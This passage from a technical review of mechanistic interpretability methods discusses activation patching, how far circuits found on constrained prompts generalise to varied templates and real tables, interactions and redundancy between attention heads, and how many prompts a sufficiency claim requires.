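Schemas require a fixed order, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyse sentences separately depending on whether they mention Mary or John first. Schemas also don't help with the output. The answers in these tasks are single tokens, and Llama 3 8B scored 0% on the greater-than task because it splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, while the prompts end after the year's first two digits.

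### Answers without a counterfactual

An explanation or a chain of reasoning has no obvious counterfactual answer, so there is no margin to calculate. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) instead measures how much a patch changes the model's predictions. At each answer token, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probability distributions with and without the patch. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and the patch's effect is the sum of the divergences over the answer.

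Sun describes two versions. The first supplies the correct earlier tokens, as in teacher forcing, and is easy to compute. The second averages over the beginnings the unpatched model might write, which takes far more computation for long answers. If the model is almost certain of the correct answer, the two give nearly the same result. Neither version shows which answer the patch makes more likely, so they can't distinguish a patch that changes 512 to 517 from one that produces nonsense.

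For open-ended responses, Sun also needed a second run to patch from. The procedure extends the prompt with padding tokens to match the length of the response, stores the activations, and copies them into a run that contains the response, presumably after the prompt so that the positions match. The padded run represents a model that has written nothing, and the patches identify components needed to produce the response.

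Sun used this comparison to measure circuit stability on a task that asks whether statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" make sense. Stability here means how similarly the model's connections rank in importance across five random parts of the dataset. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it was significantly higher when the models reasoned step by step. But a response differs from padding in topic, grammar, format and reasoning, so this comparison can't isolate one variable as a row or column counterfactual does. The padding itself may also change the activations, and Sun's description includes neither masking nor a control with different padding.

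### Choosing a method

The first decision is whether the research question depends on the length of the value. An experiment on how a model locates a cell can use single-digit values, and restricting the vocabulary this way is better than any of these methods. This is especially true for experiments on single attention heads at the end of the prompt, because a longer answer spreads the computation over several positions. It is also true for comparisons between models whose tokenizers split numbers differently.

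If the question is about long numbers or technical terms, the method depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a patch restore a long answer? | Whole-answer margin, with answers of equal length | Later digits may reflect copying |
| Does a patch restore the start of the answer? | First token only, if the first tokens differ | Leaves the rest untested |
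| Does the model use this name at this layer? | Patch the whole name, with a counterfactual of equal length | Doesn't show which subword matters |
| How does the model assemble the name? | Patch each subword separately | Mixed names can have no correct answer |
| Do later layers read the name from its end? | Patch the last subword | Fails before the name is assembled |
| Which circuit handles varied sentences? | Named spans | Needs a fixed order and a good choice of spans |
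| Which components produce a free response? | Padded comparison run | Changes many variables at once |

A prompt can often include multi-token terms and still have single-token answers. For example, a researcher who studies drug names can use them as row names in a table and fill the cells with single digits. One logit per answer is then enough to score the output.

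## How far results from constrained prompts carry over

A mechanism found on tables of acronyms and single digits may be specific to such tables. Real tables contain long names, repeated values and empty cells, and people word their questions in many ways. If the model handles these cases differently, a precise result about artificial prompts explains little about how it handles real ones.

*TinySQL* (Harrasse, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen. The researchers trained small models to turn a request such as "show me the type and date from the orders table" into an SQL database query. The prompt also contains a definition of the table. In the simplest prompts, the request and the definition use the same names, so the model can copy a name from either. The researchers replaced names in one place at a time and found that a two-layer model took the table's name from the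 definition and the column names from the request. Copying column names from the request fails when the request asks for "earnings" and the column is called "salary".

The lookup task has a similar weakness, because matching tokens would no longer find the headers if the question paraphrased them.

To test how far a result carries over, a researcher can find the mechanism under tight control and then relax one constraint at a time. If the mechanism's components stop mattering at some step, the constraint relaxed there is the likely reason. Starting with natural prompts wouldn't solve the problem, because the effect of a patch between two loosely matched prompts would have too many possible explanations.

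Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, worked in this order. They studied how Pythia 1B chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". All nouns and verbs were single tokens, and the two prompts differed only in the subject's number. Using 400 such pairs, they found a circuit of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. They then tested it on other sentences:

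| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| No distracting noun | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from WikiText | 73% | 82% |

Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when averages replace the circuit's activations. Sufficiency compares the effect of swapping the circuit's activations between the two prompts with the effect of changing the subject itself. The circuit worked almost as well on the 80 natural sentences as on the original template. But the researchers wrote the second sentence of each pair by hand, so these prompts were still closely matched. The circuit failed on templates with an added adverb.

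Results on induction heads also carry over. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used synthetic sequences to find four induction heads in the model OLMoE, then switched them off on ordinary web text. Where the next token continued an earlier repetition, this reduced top-1 accuracy 7.5 times as much as switching off random heads from the same layers.

Other circuits carry over only partly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for telling living things from objects. Most still worked when only the data or only the type of target changed, although Qwen's circuit reached 33% accuracy on new data. In a third set-up, none of the models' circuits worked.

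### Rare names

Most single-token strings are common, so a mechanism found with them might not apply to rare names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, after which the model should repeat the target. Every word is a single token. The words are divided into four frequency bands with matching word lengths, and all the words in a prompt come from one band.

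The researchers extracted circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits from different bands contained partly different connections, but connections found in only one band improved accuracy in the other bands 81% to 97% as much as in their own.

In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found with the two rarer word bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more frequent bands, but circuits found with the more frequent bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which may explain the difference. In a second task, on subject-verb agreement, four of the five models showed the opposite pattern, so better transfer from rarer to more frequent words isn't a general rule.

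The deciding test for table lookup is to find the relevant heads using prompts with common acronyms, then switch off those same heads in prompts with rarer acronyms and compare the effect with that of switching off random heads. Two-token names should be tested last and separately, because they also require the model to assemble the name. All the words in the copying study were single tokens, so it provides no evidence about two-token names.

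### Other templates

The evidence against relying on one template is stronger. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different templates, then measured how many connections the circuits shared. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the John and Mary task, in the greater-than task, and in Pythia 160M.

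Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in countless ways. They also patched a circuit from one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

Low overlap alone doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. In the copying study, two circuits for Pythia 1.4B shared only 38.5% of their combined connections even when both came from the same frequency band, apparently because the search picked at random among interchangeable connections. But random picks wouldn't sort the templates into two clear groups, so the wording does seem to affect which connections the model uses.

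In a different model, Yao and colleagues found an agreement circuit that worked in four templates. They measured effects, which a researcher needs to know, rather than overlap. A researcher can test a lookup mechanism in the same way by rewriting the same table with commas, in HTML or as sentences, and checking whether patching the original heads still changes the answer. If it doesn't, the result applies only to the original template.

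Similar accuracy on two formats can't replace this test. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Qwen2.5 7B answered 62.2% of questions correctly with tables in Markdown, which separates cells with bars, and 61.4% with tables in HTML. Yet attention in the early layers was more spread out with HTML. The models' internal vectors for the two formats became more similar in deeper layers, which makes a shared mechanism there plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

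### Real tables and wrong answers

That study covers 16 models and 2,000 questions from four benchmarks, with tables that average about 650 to 1,000 tokens. Half of the questions concern tables with headers on several levels. Some questions require more than a lookup, for example finding the nation with the most gold medals.

Attention first spread across the whole table, then concentrated on the relevant cells in the middle layers, and later spread out again. This broadly fits the stages that Zhang and colleagues found with artificial tables. To test whether this attention mattered, the researchers blocked attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time, in five models. Blocking it in either of the first two quarters reduced accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points.

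The model families differed in the last quarter. TAMA, a version of Llama trained for table tasks, lost 58.8 and 56.3 points in the first two quarters but only 6.5 in the last. Qwen-based models lost much of their accuracy in every quarter. Llama models therefore seem to extract most of the information they need from the table before the last quarter, while Qwen models are still extracting it then. This comparison doesn't depend on a counterfactual prompt or an effect score.

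The early losses are harder to interpret. If the block also covered attention between table tokens, as the description suggests, it would have prevented the model from assembling split words and linking cells to headers. Without this information, the model would fail no matter where it normally finds the cell.

The study also includes wrong answers, which most patching experiments discard. For 200 lookup questions, the researchers listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15:

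| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the list includes the correct cell | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| Share of wrong answers in which the list lacks it | 52.8% | 74.4% |

When Llama attended to the right cell, about a third of its answers were still wrong, and these cases made up nearly half of its errors. The model may have processed the question incorrectly, or found the cell without passing on its value.

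The table leaves out the accuracy for questions where the correct cell was missing from the list. It would be about 44% for Llama and 58% for Qwen if the models did as well overall on these 200 questions as on all 2,000. Attention would then predict success, but the models would still have answered many questions correctly when the correct cell was missing from the list. The figures are correlations, since the researchers didn't redirect the attention to see whether the answers improved.

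Patching could show whether the mechanism found on prompts the model answers correctly is the one that fails on the others. Suppose a model reads a cell correctly under one wording of the question but not under another. The researcher can copy the last position's activation from the successful run into the failed one, at the layers that normally carry the cell's address. If this corrects the answer, the model had failed to find the cell. If only patches in later layers help, it probably found the cell but didn't pass on the value.

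### Meaningful values and harder tasks

Many real values are connected with their headers in a way that random digits are not. A model can give the capital of France without reading the table, so heads that look up digits may play little part in its answer. To test this, a researcher can put "Rome" in the cell for France's capital. An answer of "Rome" then comes from the table and an answer of "Paris" from memory, and patching the heads identified using digits shows whether they help produce "Rome".

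The two routes can use different components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports on small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, switching off components confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The method that had found no functional difference between frequency bands detected this difference.

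Harrasse and colleagues made their task harder in steps. The first level only selects columns, the second also sorts the results, and the third adds operations such as counts and averages. Two further levels add filters and combine tables. Other versions replace names with synonyms. They took a two-layer model trained on the third level, looked for the important attention heads at each of the first three levels, and switched off the rest. Each layer has 16 heads, numbered from 0.

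| Level of the prompts | Heads kept in the second layer | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 15 | 97.6% |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 15 | 74.6% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 11, 15 | 78.3% |

Six heads appear at all three levels, whereas random sets of these sizes would share about one. In the first layer, the three sets share seven heads, compared with about five expected by chance. The model therefore seems to reuse much of its circuit for harder queries, although the lower accuracy at levels 2 and 3 suggests that the selected heads are not the full circuit.

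A second method, which splits activations into features, ranked the heads that process table names, and the rankings differed somewhat between models trained on different levels. In the first layer, heads 1, 8 and 10 were always among the top four. In the second layer, head 13 ranked first in the models trained on levels 1 and 2, but head 6 ranked first in the model trained on level 3. Synonyms barely changed the rankings.

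Since each level had its own model, the change from head 13 to head 6 could come from the training rather than the prompts. The two methods also give different results, since head 6 is missing from all three sets in the table. Activation patching results varied noticeably from prompt to prompt even within a level, so average effects may not describe most individual prompts well.

### States that no prompt produces

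A patch can create a state that the model never reaches by itself, and later layers could then respond unusually. Careful prompts reduce this risk but can't remove it.

A researcher can check for this in the table task, as Variengien and Winsor did for request-patching. If a patch copies only the column from (GPS, CEO) into (DNA, FBI), the later activations should resemble those of an ordinary run on (DNA, CEO).

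Patching one component at a time also leaves many combinations untested. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference would still do so after an earlier head changes, which single patches generally can't show.

Suppose the output of head A feeds into head B, and the numbers a and b summarize their outputs. Normally b = a + 1. Here are two possible rules for the logit difference:

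- **Rule 1:** a + b
- **Rule 2:** a + b + a(b − a − 1)

| Patch | a | b | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone, B recomputes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| B alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, with B held at 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| A and B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The extra term in rule 2 is zero whenever the researcher patches only one head, so no amount of single-head data can distinguish the rules. Kadu and colleagues calculated how much of a rule such data leaves undetermined if the rule is a polynomial of degree three or less and the heads are linked linearly, as here. With two heads, the polynomial has 10 coefficients and single-head patches determine only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five heads, they determine 16 out of 56, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

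Links in real models aren't exactly linear. The researchers examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, each with a pair of attention outputs. Single patches could in principle detect every interaction term predicted from the link, but often only weakly. In 171 runs, the mean square of the predicted interaction was more than ten times as large when they patched both outputs as when they patched only one.

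They also propose a direct test, which uses four of the rows above:

contrast = (A and B) − (A, with B held) − (B alone) + (no patch)

The contrast is 0 if B has the same effect before and after A changes. It is 6 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 for rule 1 and 8 + 1 − 4 + 1 = 6 for rule 2.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 small. Head A steers the model away from the repeated name, and head B copies the right name. In the typical run, the root mean square of the contrast over 256 combinations of outputs was 2.62% of B's usual effect. Individual combinations deviated more, with a median maximum of 17.4%. In a replication on 24 new prompts, the contrast stayed within both of the replication's limits in all eight templates.

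B's effect therefore carried over well in this case. But the researchers set B's output themselves, so they didn't test whether A changes it. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those contrasts were too small to distinguish from rounding error.

### Components that hide one another

Some heads can make up for one another. This redundancy is a property of the model, so no choice of prompts removes it. A researcher has to patch several heads at once, and the number of possible sets grows quickly.

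He, Wu and colleagues searched such sets of heads systematically in *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026). They used pairs of prompts about John and Mary that differed only in the repeated name. For each pair, they copied the outputs of a set of heads at the last token from one prompt, the donor, to the other. The copy succeeded if the model then preferred the donor's answer, and they called a set sufficient if it succeeded for more than 90% of the pairs.

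In GPT-2 small, no single head or pair of heads fully carried the answer, but three heads together did. Patching heads one or two at a time would therefore have missed the full set. Five models with the same architecture but different random seeds each needed only two heads, although all six models had similar accuracy (98.9% to 99.8%).

The researchers also compared ten training runs of Pythia 160M that differed only in their random seed. All ten ended with 91% to 99% accuracy on this task. Two models needed one head, four needed two heads, and three needed three heads. For the remaining model, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

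The heads also changed during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 on, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Yao and colleagues saw a similar shift in Pythia 1B, where two heads in the last layer handled agreement early in training, but a head two layers below later became the main one. A result about particular heads may therefore not apply to another version of the same model, even if both are equally accurate.

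A further question is how many prompts a claim about a circuit requires. Suppose a set of heads succeeds with probability p, and a researcher wants to establish that p exceeds a threshold t, with at most a 5% risk of asserting this falsely. He and colleagues prove that the average number of trials must be at least

ln(1/0.05) / D, where D = p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t)).

For a threshold of 90%, a set with a success rate of 95% needs at least about 180 trials, and one with a rate of 91% needs about 5,200. Near the threshold, halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

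Small samples are especially risky when a researcher tests many sets on the same prompts and keeps the best. In the GPT-2 models, when the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method produced a false finding of sufficiency 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

He and colleagues then tested claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" in seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They recorded each claim in advance, along with a predicted range for the number of interventions it would need, and kept running new prompt pairs until the evidence was strong enough. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of these.

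Showing that no smaller set is enough takes many more interventions, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. Excluding all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and excluding all pairs of heads took 100,000 to 300,000. These guarantees also cover only the kind of prompt that the researchers sampled. The prompts in each pair had equal lengths and different one-token answers, so a confirmed claim could still fail on text without these constraints.
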